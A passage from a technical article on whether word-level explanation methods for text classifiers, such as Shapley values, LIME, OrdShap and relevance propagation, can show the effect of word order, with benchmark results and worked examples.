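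Models trained the ordinary way still have this weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS examples where the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Training designed to counter such shortcuts raised the HANS score on these examples to 54.3%, though the result varied widely between runs.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) studies pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". It also gives a rare estimate of how often such pairs occur naturally. Among 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, about 1,000 had identical bags of words, and only 20% of those differed in meaning. A model that labels every pair with identical words as a paraphrase would therefore get roughly 200 of them wrong, or one in 2,000 of all the pairs.

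To create harder cases, Zhang and colleagues had a program swap words of the same type, such as two places or two adjectives, and keep the result only if it read naturally. Human raters judged that the meaning had changed in 67% of the pairs made from Quora questions and 88% of those made from Wikipedia sentences.

BERT trained on ordinary Quora pairs scored 90.5% on other ordinary pairs but 33.5% on the swapped ones. About 31% of the swapped pairs were paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would have scored almost as well. After also training on about 12,000 swapped pairs, BERT scored 85.0% on new swapped pairs and still scored 90.5% on ordinary ones. The same added training improved a classifier based on single words and pairs of neighboring words only from 29.0% to 30.0% on swapped pairs.

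Negation can have the same effect in a single text. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" contain the same words but express opposite opinions. "I did not say he had left" and "I did say he had not left" also share a bag of words, but only the second reports that he stayed. Hessel and Schofield used diagnostic examples to find where BERT's performance dropped most without word order. On double negation, its score fell from 31.7 to −4.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Its scores also fell on quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and on temporal statements such as "Mary left before John entered".

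Models can learn to handle negation if their training data require it. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on ScoNe-NLI, a benchmark that tests which part of a sentence a negation applies to. The models' accuracy ranged from 93.5% to 100% across its six test sets.

### Larger language models

Newer and larger models can follow rules about word order when a task requires it. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) gave models the grammar and vocabulary of two invented languages and asked them to translate from one to the other. Only an exact match counted as correct, so the right words in the wrong order scored zero. The source language always used subject-verb-object order, as English does. The target language either used the same order, put the verb last, or used object-verb-subject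 order. GPT-5's accuracy was about the same in all three cases, although fewer than 1% of the world's languages use object-verb-subject order. Long sentences and large grammars reduced accuracy far more.

A model that can use word order may not rely on it for a given prediction. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) gave language models questions along with two facts needed to answer them. Shuffling all the words in both facts barely affected performance. The models may have combined the words without regard to order, or restored the order internally before answering. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Word Order's Impacts*, concluded that ChatGPT relies on word order, but couldn't settle whether order is redundant given the meanings of the words.

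Language models often fail to restore scrambled text to its original order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) built OrderProbe from 3,543 four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which, unlike most sentences, has only one accepted order. They presented every expression in all 23 wrong orders and asked twelve models for the original. The models recovered 12% to 31% without written reasoning, and the best result with it was 62%, by DeepSeek-V3.2. Many models explained the meaning correctly but still got the order wrong.

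OrderProbe tests reconstruction, so it doesn't measure how often order affects a classification. A model could detect that an expression is scrambled without being able to repair it. Kang and colleagues tested models available between October 2025 and January 2026, some of them small, and later models may do better.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of word order on answers more directly in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They had three models write out their reasoning on difficult problems, shuffled all the words of that reasoning, and had the same models answer immediately. The table shows accuracy with the original and the shuffled reasoning.

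| Problems | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1-671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 78.0% → 77.7% | 91.3% → 62.2% | 88.7% → 89.7% |
| Programming | 55.9% → 0.3% | 50.3% → 31.1% | 63.5% → 27.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 58.1% → 48.0% | 71.2% → 55.6% | 78.8% → 69.7% |

For two of the models, word order in the reasoning made almost no difference in mathematics. The reasoning usually contains the final number, and a model can find it even when the words are scrambled. Masking all the digits reduced accuracy to zero. Scrambled reasoning was much less useful for writing programs, which only work if their parts are in the right order.

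A network's representation of a sentence can also differ from what the network can extract from it. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentence representations in four large models. The similarity between representations reflected grammatical structure but not whether the same person was doing the action, which is what people attend to when they judge similarity. Some attention heads still reliably tracked who did what to whom, so the models have this information, but it influences their overall representations less than it influences human judgments.

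### Where a bag-of-words reading is roughly safe

Treating a prediction as a response to a bag of words is safest when the label depends on topic or tone. Hessel and Schofield tested three such tasks outside GLUE. Without word order, BERT's score for detecting offensive posts fell only from 84.1 to 83.4, and its accuracy in predicting which online posts would be controversial fell from 65.2% to 64.1%. In sorting medical transcripts into 40 categories, BERT did better with shuffled words (34.3%) than with normal text (30.1%), and a simple classifier using averaged embeddings did better than either (39.4%). Most film reviews are also like this, except those whose label depends on a negation or a contrast.

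Matching tasks need more caution. In ordinary data, a model can often tell whether a passage answers a question, or whether two questions are duplicates, by finding similar words in both texts. Word order may then hardly matter, but the explanation still has to show which words match.

A bag-of-words reading is unsafe for judging grammar, and for any label that depends on who did something to whom, which way something moved, what happened first or what a negation applies to. Inference and paraphrase tasks contain many such cases when their builders look for them, but few otherwise. The one-in-2,000 rate from Quora is therefore weak evidence about other applications. For the insurer judging which of two drivers was at fault, word order could matter in almost every report.

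## Which explanations can show word order?

To explain why a model assigned fault to one of two drivers, it helps to know what it would have predicted if the drivers had swapped places in the report. Deleting words never produces that text. Two methods based on Shapley values reorder the words and score each word's presence and position separately. Other methods trace position inside the network, keep neighboring words together, score words jointly, or show the reader a reordered text. A simple test of each method is whether its explanations differ between classifiers A and B, which had identical word scores for "dogs chase cats" although only A uses word order.

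### Scoring each word and each place

Lu and Datta extended the Shapley value to cover order. Their Order-sensitive Shapley Values treat a text of n words as a game with 2n players, namely the n words and the n places where they stand. A word's ordinary score measures the effect of its presence. Its order score measures the effect of its standing in its original place. The formula is the usual one with 2n instead of n:

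φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (2n − |S| − 1)! / (2n)! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The set S can contain a word without its place, or a place without its word. To find v(S), the method replaces the words missing from S with a mask or with random words, shuffles the words whose places are missing, and averages the model's output over the resulting texts.

There are two ways to shuffle. In the absolute version, words whose places are in S stay in place and the others trade places. If the text is "a b c d" and S contains the places of a and b, the possible results are "a b c d" and "a b d c". In the relative version, a and b can move as long as they keep their positions relative to each other, so "c a b d" and "c d a b" are also possible. A high absolute score means that the output depends on a word's exact place, while a high relative score means that it depends on the word's position relative to others.

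The absolute version gives these scores for "dogs chase cats", assuming that both classifiers skip masked words:

| Player | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.217 | 0.333 |
| "chase" | 0.183 | 0.333 |
| "cats" | 0.217 | 0.333 |
| place of "dogs" | 0.158 | 0 |
| place of "chase" | 0.067 | 0 |
| place of "cats" | 0.158 | 0 |

The explanations of A and B now differ. Each column adds up to the classifier's output of 1. B's order scores are zero, as they are for any classifier that ignores order. "Chase" has the smallest order score for A because it is also in the middle of "cats chase dogs", so holding it in place doesn't prevent a reversal.

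A can't decide anything without word order, but its order scores total 0.383. Order has no effect until at least two of the words are present, so the formula gives part of the credit to the words. The total therefore doesn't measure how much of A's decision depends on order.

### Three rules with the same word scores

Lu and Datta tested the method on sequences of eight symbols. They trained networks on three rules. A sequence is positive under the first rule if it begins with a repeated symbol, under the second if any two neighbors are the same, and under the third if any symbol occurs twice. The sequence 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 is positive under all three. They then explained the networks' predictions for 1,000 sequences that began with a repeated symbol. Every network classified nearly all of these sequences correctly.

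| Rule | Ordinary Shapley values | Order scores, absolute | Order scores, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a repeat | first two symbols | first two places | all places about equally |
| Neighbors the same | first two symbols | first two places | first two places |
| Any repeat | first two symbols | none | none |

Ordinary Shapley values give the three networks the same map. Order scores show that the third rule ignores order, and comparing the two versions distinguishes the other two rules. If a sequence must begin with the repeat, moving almost any symbol can push the repeated pair out of position, so every position gets some credit. If the repeat can be anywhere, it only matters that the two symbols stay together.

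Because the rules are known, Lu and Datta could correlate the scores with the right answer. For the Transformer they trained, the correlation averaged 0.96 for the absolute version, 0.89 for the relative version and 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values.

Ordinary Shapley values include no order scores, so Lu and Datta counted those scores as zeros when they calculated the 0.76. With zeros for order, even perfect word scores would have a correlation of 0.65 with the correct answer for each of the two rules that involve order, and 1 for the third. The average is 0.77, close to the 0.76 they found. On the word scores alone, ordinary Shapley values reached 0.99, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the missing order scores rather than from errors about the words.

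Gradient methods did much worse. In a Transformer with position embeddings, these methods can score a word's embedding and its position embedding separately, but the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.40 and varied widely between runs. Even for the words alone, they were no higher than 0.55. Lu and Datta suggest that moving gradually from a blank position embedding to a real one gives the network inputs that correspond to no valid sequence.

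### What order scores found in language models

Lu and Datta compared three versions of BERT on HANS, a test set in which the second sentence often reuses the words of the first without following from it. One version had ordinary training on MNLI. Another had extra training examples with subject and object swapped, such as "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The third had further training on examples that a simple bag-of-words model could not learn.

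The table shows total scores for HANS cases where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Positive scores count toward the wrong answer, that it does follow. The last column comes from an extra test in which the second sentence exactly copied the first, so it always followed.

| Training | Word scores | Order scores | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
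| With exchanged sentences | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| With hard examples | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

Both kinds of extra training reduced the influence of shared words, and the two resulting models looked alike under ordinary Shapley values. But the order scores of the model trained on exchanged sentences had hardly changed. The copied sentences showed that this model had become less likely to predict that one sentence follows from another with the same words, even when the two were identical.

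Lu and Datta conclude that the model trained on hard examples had learned more about order, but the order scores give mixed evidence for this. When the second sentence does follow, those scores changed more in the model trained on exchanged sentences (from −0.37 to −0.09) than in the one trained on hard examples (to −0.22). The test with copies is stronger evidence for their conclusion. They also say in their abstract that ordinary BERT uses only the occurrence of words, which is hard to reconcile with an order total of −0.60.

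The results on negation are more convincing, because the scores helped predict an error. Lu and Datta generated 3,072 sentences such as "The movie is not good", and four models classified nearly all of them correctly. The two words in "not bad" had high order scores for all four models. The order scores for "not good" were smaller, and negligible for BERT and DistilBERT. "Not" counts as negative by itself, so a model can label "not good" correctly without determining what "not" applies to.

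If so, a "not" that applies to something else should mislead these two models. Lu and Datta added phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of sentences like "The movie is good". The accuracy of BERT and DistilBERT on positive sentences fell from 100% to 85%, while RoBERTa and StructBERT stayed at 100%. BERT and DistilBERT recovered almost completely when the phrase followed a comma or came at the beginning of the sentence. The error therefore depended on "not" being right next to "good", and not only on its presence.

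Order scores also predicted a grammatical error. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The surgeons that the chef owes ___ short", where the noun nearer the blank differs in number from the subject. In one kind of relative clause, the subject's order score was higher in the absolute version than in the relative version, which suggested that the models relied on the subject's exact position. When Lu and Datta shifted the subject one place by putting a punctuation mark or other symbol in front of the sentence, accuracy fell by 4 to 14 percentage points for this kind of clause. For the other kind, it fell by 5 points in one model and not at all in the other three.

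The word "that" had a high order score in these sentences but little effect as a word, so an ordinary heat map would have left it almost blank. It does not indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, but its position marks where the clause begins.

### Scoring a word in every possible place

A single order score doesn't say where a word would have more effect. *OrdShap*, the 2025 method whose medical example appeared earlier, answers that question with a table that has one row per word and one column per place. Each entry is

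γ(i, ℓ) = Σ_S Σ_σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / ((n − 1)! n!) ] × ( v(S, σ) − v(S \ {i}, σ) )

The sums run over all sets S that contain word i and all arrangements σ that put it in place ℓ. The term v(S, σ) is the model's output when the words are in arrangement σ and those outside S are masked. So γ(i, ℓ) is the average Shapley value of word i over all arrangements that put it in place ℓ.

Two numbers summarize each row. The value score is the row's average. The position score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the row, so a negative slope means the word adds more to the output when it comes early.

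The paper illustrates this with a game in which a player draws items one after another. Only items drawn after a bag count. A hat is worth 3 points, a pair of gloves is worth 2, and the bag itself is worth nothing. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove scores 0, because the hats come before the bag and the gloves don't make a pair. Every ordinary Shapley value is also 0, because removing items never creates any points.

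A hat in fourth place has three of the other five places in front of it, so the bag comes first in three fifths of the arrangements. The bag is also present in half of the comparisons that make up a Shapley value. The hat's entry is therefore 3 × 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.9. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Item | Place 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
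| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hats are worth more when they come late, and the bag is worth more when it comes early. (The paper's text attributes the strongly negative slope to the hats, but by its own formula the slope belongs to the bag.)

### Patients and film reviews

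The main experiments in *OrdShap* used two collections of intensive-care records. BERT models took each patient's tests and medications as a sequence of tokens and predicted whether the patient would die and whether the stay would last at least three days. To test the position scores, the researchers moved tokens toward the start or end of the sequence, depending on the sign of each token's score, and recorded the model's probability for the class it had first predicted. The table gives the average of this probability as they moved more tokens, which should be high if the position scores are right.

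| Prediction | *OrdShap* position scores | Best other method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| eICU, long stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The comparison with other methods favors *OrdShap*, because LIME and SHAP scores were not designed to show in which direction to move a token. The fairer comparison, with random scores, shows that the position scores contain information about the hospital models, especially those trained on eICU.

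For film reviews, the scores made little difference. That experiment moved whole sentences, so it shows that sentence order hardly mattered to this sentiment model, but it provides no evidence about word order within a sentence.

In a separate test that both masked and shuffled tokens, the value scores beat all the other methods in nine of ten comparisons, although most of the margins were below 0.01.

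In one patient's record, SHAP gave a high score to a bedside glucose test, a routine test that reveals little about how ill someone is. *OrdShap* attributed most of the effect to position, because a test late in the sequence indicated a longer stay. A doctor who saw only the SHAP score might have looked for something alarming in the test itself.

### How the two reordering methods differ

*OrdShap* claims to be, to its authors' knowledge, the first method to separate the effect of a feature's value from the effect of its position. Lu and Datta's method did so three years earlier, but *OrdShap* doesn't cite it. The table of words and positions is new, however, and so is the direction of the effect.

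The methods also answer different questions, as classifiers A and B show. These are the *OrdShap* scores for "dogs chase cats":

| Word | A, value | A, position | B, value | B, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| chase | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| cats | 0 | +0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

For A, no word has a value on its own. "Dogs" counts toward "original" when it comes early, and "cats" counts toward "original" when it comes late, which is close to a description of the rule. Lu and Datta's scores for A are harder to interpret because they divide the credit between the words and their positions.

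*OrdShap* averages over every arrangement, so it produces the same table for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Its value scores add up to the average output over all orders, which is 0 for A, but A actually outputs +1 for one sentence and −1 for the other. In the game with the hats, the value scores add up to 4.5 although the sequence scored 0. To connect the table with the prediction, a reader has to look up each word's current position. Lu and Datta's scores always add up to the actual output minus the output for an empty text, and they change sign when A receives the reversed sentence.

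A straight line can also completely miss an effect of order. One example is Lu and Datta's rule that two neighboring symbols must be the same. In a sequence of eight symbols with one repeat, a copy of the repeated symbol has two neighbors if it is in the middle but only one if it is at either end. Its row in the *OrdShap* table is therefore lower at both ends and flat in between, so the line's slope is exactly zero. A user who saw only the position scores would conclude that order didn't matter. Lu and Datta's order scores detect this rule, and their relative version shows that the repeat needn't be at the beginning.

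### Giving credit to position encodings

Relevance propagation can also treat position as a separate input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules for transformers passed no relevance to the position encodings. Their method treats each input as a pair of token and position.

If a model adds position embeddings to word embeddings, the new rule splits the relevance of each entry in the sum between word and position in proportion to what each contributed. For example, if an entry of 4 is the sum of 3 from the word and 1 from the position, and its relevance is 8, the word gets 6 and the position gets 2. Many newer models, including LLaMA, instead use rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors used to compute attention by an angle that depends on position. This happens in every layer, so the method adds up the positional relevance from all layers.

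Bakish and colleagues build a small model in which attention depends only on the distance between tokens and all the weights that carry information about the words are zero. The output therefore depends entirely on position, but the earlier rules give every token a score of zero. The new rule assigns the relevance to the positions.

They also tested the method on larger models by masking tokens in order of their scores and recording how the prediction changed. Higher numbers are better:

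| Model and task | Earlier rules | Position only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |

Surprisingly, scores from position alone do about as well as the earlier method. But this test doesn't move any tokens, so it can't establish that positional relevance reflects the effect of order. The final map also adds the two kinds of relevance into one number per token, so a reader would need to see the two maps separately to learn anything about position.

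Even then, positional relevance doesn't prove that order matters. A model could add up one number for each word and one for each position, with 2 for "dogs", 1 for "cats", 0.5 for first position and 1 for second. Its output would be 4.5 for both "dogs cats" and "cats dogs". The rule would still assign 1.5 of that to position, because the position numbers are part of the sum. Such a map shows that position encodings contributed to the output, but finding out whether a different order would have changed it requires reordering the input.

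### Keeping neighbors together

LIME deletes words at random, which often separates words that belong together. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) considered this unsuitable for networks that are sensitive to word order. Their variant, LIMSSE, instead samples 3,000 unbroken stretches of one to six words and fits a linear model to the network's outputs for them.

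LIMSSE worked well when short phrases decided the label. Poerner and colleagues joined sentences from different newsgroup posts or restaurant reviews and checked whether the top-scoring word came from a text with the predicted label. LIMSSE did best in eight of ten comparisons.

LIMSSE failed when the relevant words were far apart. In a test of predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, the explanation should have ranked the subject as the most important word. LIMSSE did so 62% to 67% of the time, no better than always choosing the word just before the verb. Relevance propagation did so 86% to 91% of the time. In "detailed information about the return of the christian religion to the islands", for instance, LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns whether or not they were the subject, because a stretch of six words is too short to include both a distant subject and its verb.

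LIMSSE can't separate classifiers A and B either. "Dogs chase cats" contains six unbroken stretches, from "dogs" to the full sentence, all in the original order, and A and B give the same output for each one.

### Scoring words jointly

Interaction scores measure how much a group of words, such as "not bad", affects the classifier's output beyond the sum of the words' individual effects. *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025) reviews several methods. SHAP interaction values take a great deal of computation, even to approximate, and Integrated Hessians, an extension of integrated gradients, scores only pairs of words. Integrated Directional Gradients can score larger groups, such as the phrases in a sentence's grammatical structure.

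Ballestero Ribó tested this last method on a BERT model that detects hate speech. Its scores for single words matched human judgments better than those of SHAP and integrated gradients but reflected the model less faithfully. Its scores for phrases did well on measures of faithfulness.

A strong interaction still doesn't show that order matters. For two words, the simplest interaction score is the output for both, minus the output for each alone, plus the output for neither. For "dogs" and "chase", this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for classifier A and also for B, which accepts any two of its three words in any order. Any method that computes interactions from deletions alone has this limitation, because it uses the same information as LIME or SHAP.

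Gradient-based interactions can differ between two such models, but they also assign a number to a group of words, not to the order of those words. They do show that the words belong together, so a user knows which words to try swapping.

### Showing a reordered text

The most direct explanation is another text with the same words and a different prediction. For classifier A, the explanation could be, "The label is 'original'. If the text were 'cats chase dogs', the label would be 'reversed'." No such explanation exists for classifier B. *OrdShap* provides a realistic example, in which reordering the patient's record often changed the predicted length of stay.

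A single example of this kind proves that order can change the prediction for these words, but it doesn't show which words caused the change, especially if many moved. A smaller reordering is more informative. If swapping the two drivers' names changes who is predicted to be at fault, the reader learns that the prediction depends on the order of those names.

Failing to find an example proves much less, because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of words. Seven different words have 5,040 arrangements, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Searching only among small changes is faster but can miss an arrangement that changes the label. In the sentence about Germany, swapping two neighboring words changes the order of just one of its 21 pairs, so the label would probably stay the same even though reversing the whole sentence flips it.

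### What the extra information costs

Reordering makes explanations slower. For sequences of only eight symbols, Lu and Datta needed 2,300 to 2,500 model evaluations per sequence, compared with 330 for ordinary Shapley values. *OrdShap* has a faster algorithm that estimates only the two summary scores and a slower one for the full table. These are the average times per explanation on a single graphics processor:

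| Data | SHAP | *OrdShap*, summary scores | *OrdShap*, full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.7 seconds | 27 seconds | 23 minutes |
| eICU, long stay | 0.7 seconds | 29 seconds | 41 minutes |
| IMDB film reviews | 1.9 seconds | 55 seconds | 11 minutes |

Half a minute may be acceptable for a disputed insurance claim, but not for highlighting every message that a moderation system flags.

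Most reordered sentences are also unnatural. A model's output for "lawyer the visited doctors the" may reveal little about how it handles real sentences, and averaging over thousands of such texts doesn't fix this. Lu and Datta accept this because they want to know how the model responds to order, including orders that never occur in the data. The problem is smaller for a classifier that detects reversed sentences, since its training data contain plenty of scrambled text. It is also smaller for hospital records, where many orders are plausible.

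*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) slides a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that the same word appears in each of the ten positions while its neighbors stay in sequence. Averaging over many words shows how much influence each position has in each layer of the network. This separates position from the identity of the words without shuffling the text into nonsense. But because the sequence never changes, the method can't show what would happen if two words traded places.

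Some apparent effects of position come from the explanation method's own bias toward certain positions. Kamp and colleagues found such biases in random sequences and also checked for them in natural text, using models that detect statements about causes. They presented three sentences in all six possible orders. The sentence with the strongest evidence appears in each position twice, so an unbiased method should favor all three positions equally. The explanations usually ranked the same sentence as most important wherever it stood, although a bias would be hard to detect with only three positions.

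Finally, explanations that include order are harder to read. For a seven-word sentence, an ordinary heat map has 7 numbers, Lu and Datta's method returns 14, and the full *OrdShap* table has 49. For a hospital record of 150 tokens, the *OrdShap* table has 22,500 numbers. A color can show how much a word counts, but there is no equally familiar way to show that the word would count for more if it came three places earlier.

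## How can a reader tell that an explanation has missed word order?

Explanations that include word order are slow to compute and hard to read, so it makes sense to check first whether an ordinary word-level explanation is missing anything. Four checks can help, none of which requires access to the model's internals. One doesn't require running the model if its accuracy is already known.

| Check | Runs of the model | Sign that order matters |
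|---|---|---|
| Train a bag-of-words classifier on the same task | none | it does much worse than the model |
| Reorder the input | one per new order | the output changes |
| Explain a sentence and its reversal | about 10,000 with LIME | the same words get different scores |
| Refit the surrogate with reordered samples | none beyond the previous check | the fit gets worse |

### Train a bag-of-words classifier

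A bag-of-words classifier indicates how much of a task a model can do without word order. On pairs of reversed sentences with opposite labels, it scores exactly 50%. A model that scores much higher on these pairs must be using order, so a list of word scores leaves out what decides the label.

On natural text, the accuracy gap is harder to interpret. In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Bogaert and Standaert (2024) trained two classifiers to sort French press articles into news and opinion. They compared the transformer CamemBERT with a logistic regression that used 18 linguistic features, such as the shares of adjectives, digits and negation words. These features don't record word positions, yet the regression labeled about 89% of the articles correctly, compared with 96% for CamemBERT. Word order may explain some of the difference, but so may words and combinations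 that the 18 features leave out.

Retraining the same network on shuffled text, as Hessel and Schofield did, is a better way to tell whether a classifier uses word order or only combinations of words. Both versions can use combinations of words, but only the one trained on the original text can use their order.

The model may use word order even when the gap is small. It may rely on order where simpler evidence would be enough, and an average over thousands of texts can hide the few whose label depends on order. The other checks therefore apply to individual predictions.

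A reader who has the training data can also quickly count how often each highlighted word occurs in each class. If "the" has the top score but is equally common in both classes, the score can't mean that "the" indicates the label by itself. Word order is one possible reason for the score, but there are others. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, give nonzero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one instrument records a signal plus an error, and another records only the error. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first, so it uses the second reading even though that reading alone contains no information about the signal.

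### Reorder the input

The most direct check is to change the order of the words and run the model again. The best changes produce another natural text. Suppose a model reads "the blue car hit the red car" and gives a 90% probability that the driver of the blue car was at fault. The user swaps "blue" and "red":

- If the probability falls to 10%, the model seems to follow who hit whom, and no list of word scores can express that.
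- If it stays at 90%, this swap doesn't matter to the model, and a highlight on "blue" may be a fair description.
- If it falls to 50%, order affects the output, but the model doesn't reliably track who hit whom.

When no natural swap is available, a reader can test random word orders. If 5% of all orders change the prediction, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But if only one order in 5,040 changes it, a sample of 59 will almost certainly miss it.

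Word scores can't replace this test. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem on the limits of SHAP and integrated gradients came up earlier, make these assumptions:

- The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output for the reference inputs. In a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference inputs include values outside the range in question.
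- The possible models include every way of continuing the behavior in question outside that range with a simple piecewise linear function. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.
- A rule for interpreting the scores has to work for all of these models, including the least favorable.

Under these assumptions, a rule's specificity can't exceed 1 minus its sensitivity. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of detecting any model that reacts to a feature, it also has at least an 80% chance of raising a false alarm for some models that don't. The rule therefore guarantees no better accuracy than answering "reacts" at random 80% of the time.

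The least favorable models might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

None of the experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a word's presence, which has only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof extends to discrete inputs, but only those with more than a few values.

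Their practical advice, to run the model many times on changed inputs, does carry over to text. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. But that guarantee depends on a limit to how fast the output can change as a feature changes. Word order has no such limit, since swapping two words can reverse a prediction that many other rearrangements leave unchanged.

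### Explain the sentence and its reversal

If a model ignores word order, deleting the same words from a sentence and from its reversal has the same effect, so a deletion method must give each word the same score in both. Different scores therefore show that the model uses order. For example, reversing "dogs chase cats" flips the sign of the Shapley values for classifier A, which uses order, but doesn't change those for classifier B, which ignores it.

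The check works better with some deletion methods than with others. With leave-one-out, all of A's words score zero in both sentences, so the check gives no warning even though A's label flips.

Shapley values add up to the output minus the output for an empty text, so they have to change whenever reversing the text changes the output. In that case, the reordering test would have been enough, and it needs less computation. Comparing the explanations before and after reversal is more useful when the output stays the same. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 if the first word is an animal and 0 otherwise outputs 1 for both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". If the explanation method replaces missing words with blanks, it gives the whole score of 1 to "dogs" in the original and to "cats" in the reversal. This shows that the classifier depends on position, and putting "chase" first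 would confirm it by changing the output to 0.

LIME's scores also vary with its random samples, so a user should first run it twice on the same sentence to see how much they vary. Readers should be more cautious with gradients, relevance propagation and attention, because the proof covers only deletion methods. Kamp and colleagues found that some methods favor certain positions even in data without a rule, so a highlight that stays on the first word after a reversal could come from the method instead of the model.

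Some researchers look for pairs of sentences with similar meanings and the same prediction, and call an explanation method fragile if it scores their words differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that the model may have processed the two sentences differently. The matching predictions are weak evidence against this, since with two labels even random reasoning would produce a match half the time. When the pair is a sentence and its reversal, a real change in processing is what the user wants to detect.

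### Refit the surrogate with reordered samples

LIME usually reports how well its surrogate imitates the model. A poor fit is a useful warning, but a good fit is little evidence that the explanation accounts for word order if all the samples have the same order. In the linear fit for "dogs chase cats", R² was 0.75 for both classifiers.

The remedy is to add the reversal of every shortened text. This produces 16 texts, counting the empty text and the single words twice. The surrogate's input records only which words are present, so it makes the same prediction for "dogs chase" and "chase dogs". A outputs +1 for one and −1 for the other, so the best prediction is 0. The best prediction is also 0 for every other pair, so R² falls to 0.

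A surrogate can recover the rule if it also has features for order. For each pair of words, such a feature could be +1 if the words stand in their original order, −1 if they stand in the opposite order, and 0 if either is missing. An ordinary linear regression then gives these results:

| Samples and features | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions, words only | R² 0.75; each word 1/2 | R² 0.75; each word 1/2 |
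| Deletions and reversals, words only | R² 0; each word 0 | R² 0.75; each word 1/2 |
| Deletions and reversals, words and order | R² 0.75; each word 0, each pair 1/2 | R² 0.75; each word 1/2, each pair 0 |

The last row describes A as a classifier that responds to the order of pairs and B as one that responds to words. Neither fit is perfect, because both classifiers need only two words and aren't exactly additive.

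Real classifiers usually fall somewhere between A and B. For each set of remaining words, let m be the average of the outputs for the original and reversed orders, and let d be half their difference. Without order features, the best possible surrogate predicts m and is wrong by d each time. Its R² therefore can't exceed

Var(m) / (Var(m) + average of d²)

For A, m is always 0, so the limit is 0. Suppose that in another model m has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the shortened texts, and that the outputs for each text and its reversal are 0.1 above and below m. The limit is then 0.09/0.10, or 0.9, and word scores miss relatively little of the model's behavior on these samples. The important comparison is between the fits with and without reversals. If R² is already low on deletions alone, something other than order, such as an interaction between words, is also lowering it.

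Software tends to report only how well the surrogate matches the classifier on texts with words deleted. The tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a version of LIME, explains why a classifier assigned a message about kidney stones to a medical newsgroup. On new samples, the surrogate and the classifier agree on 98.6% of labels, with more weight on samples close to the original. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart their probabilities are, is 0.020, where 0 is a perfect match. From these scores, the tutorial concludes that the explanation is likely, though not guaranteed, to be correct.

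Classifier A would pass this test. If we treat its outputs on shortened versions of "dogs chase cats" as two labels, 0 and 1, a surrogate that gives every word one point and sets the threshold at 1.5 points gets all eight labels right. If the surrogate's probabilities rise steeply enough at the threshold, the KL divergence is also close to 0.

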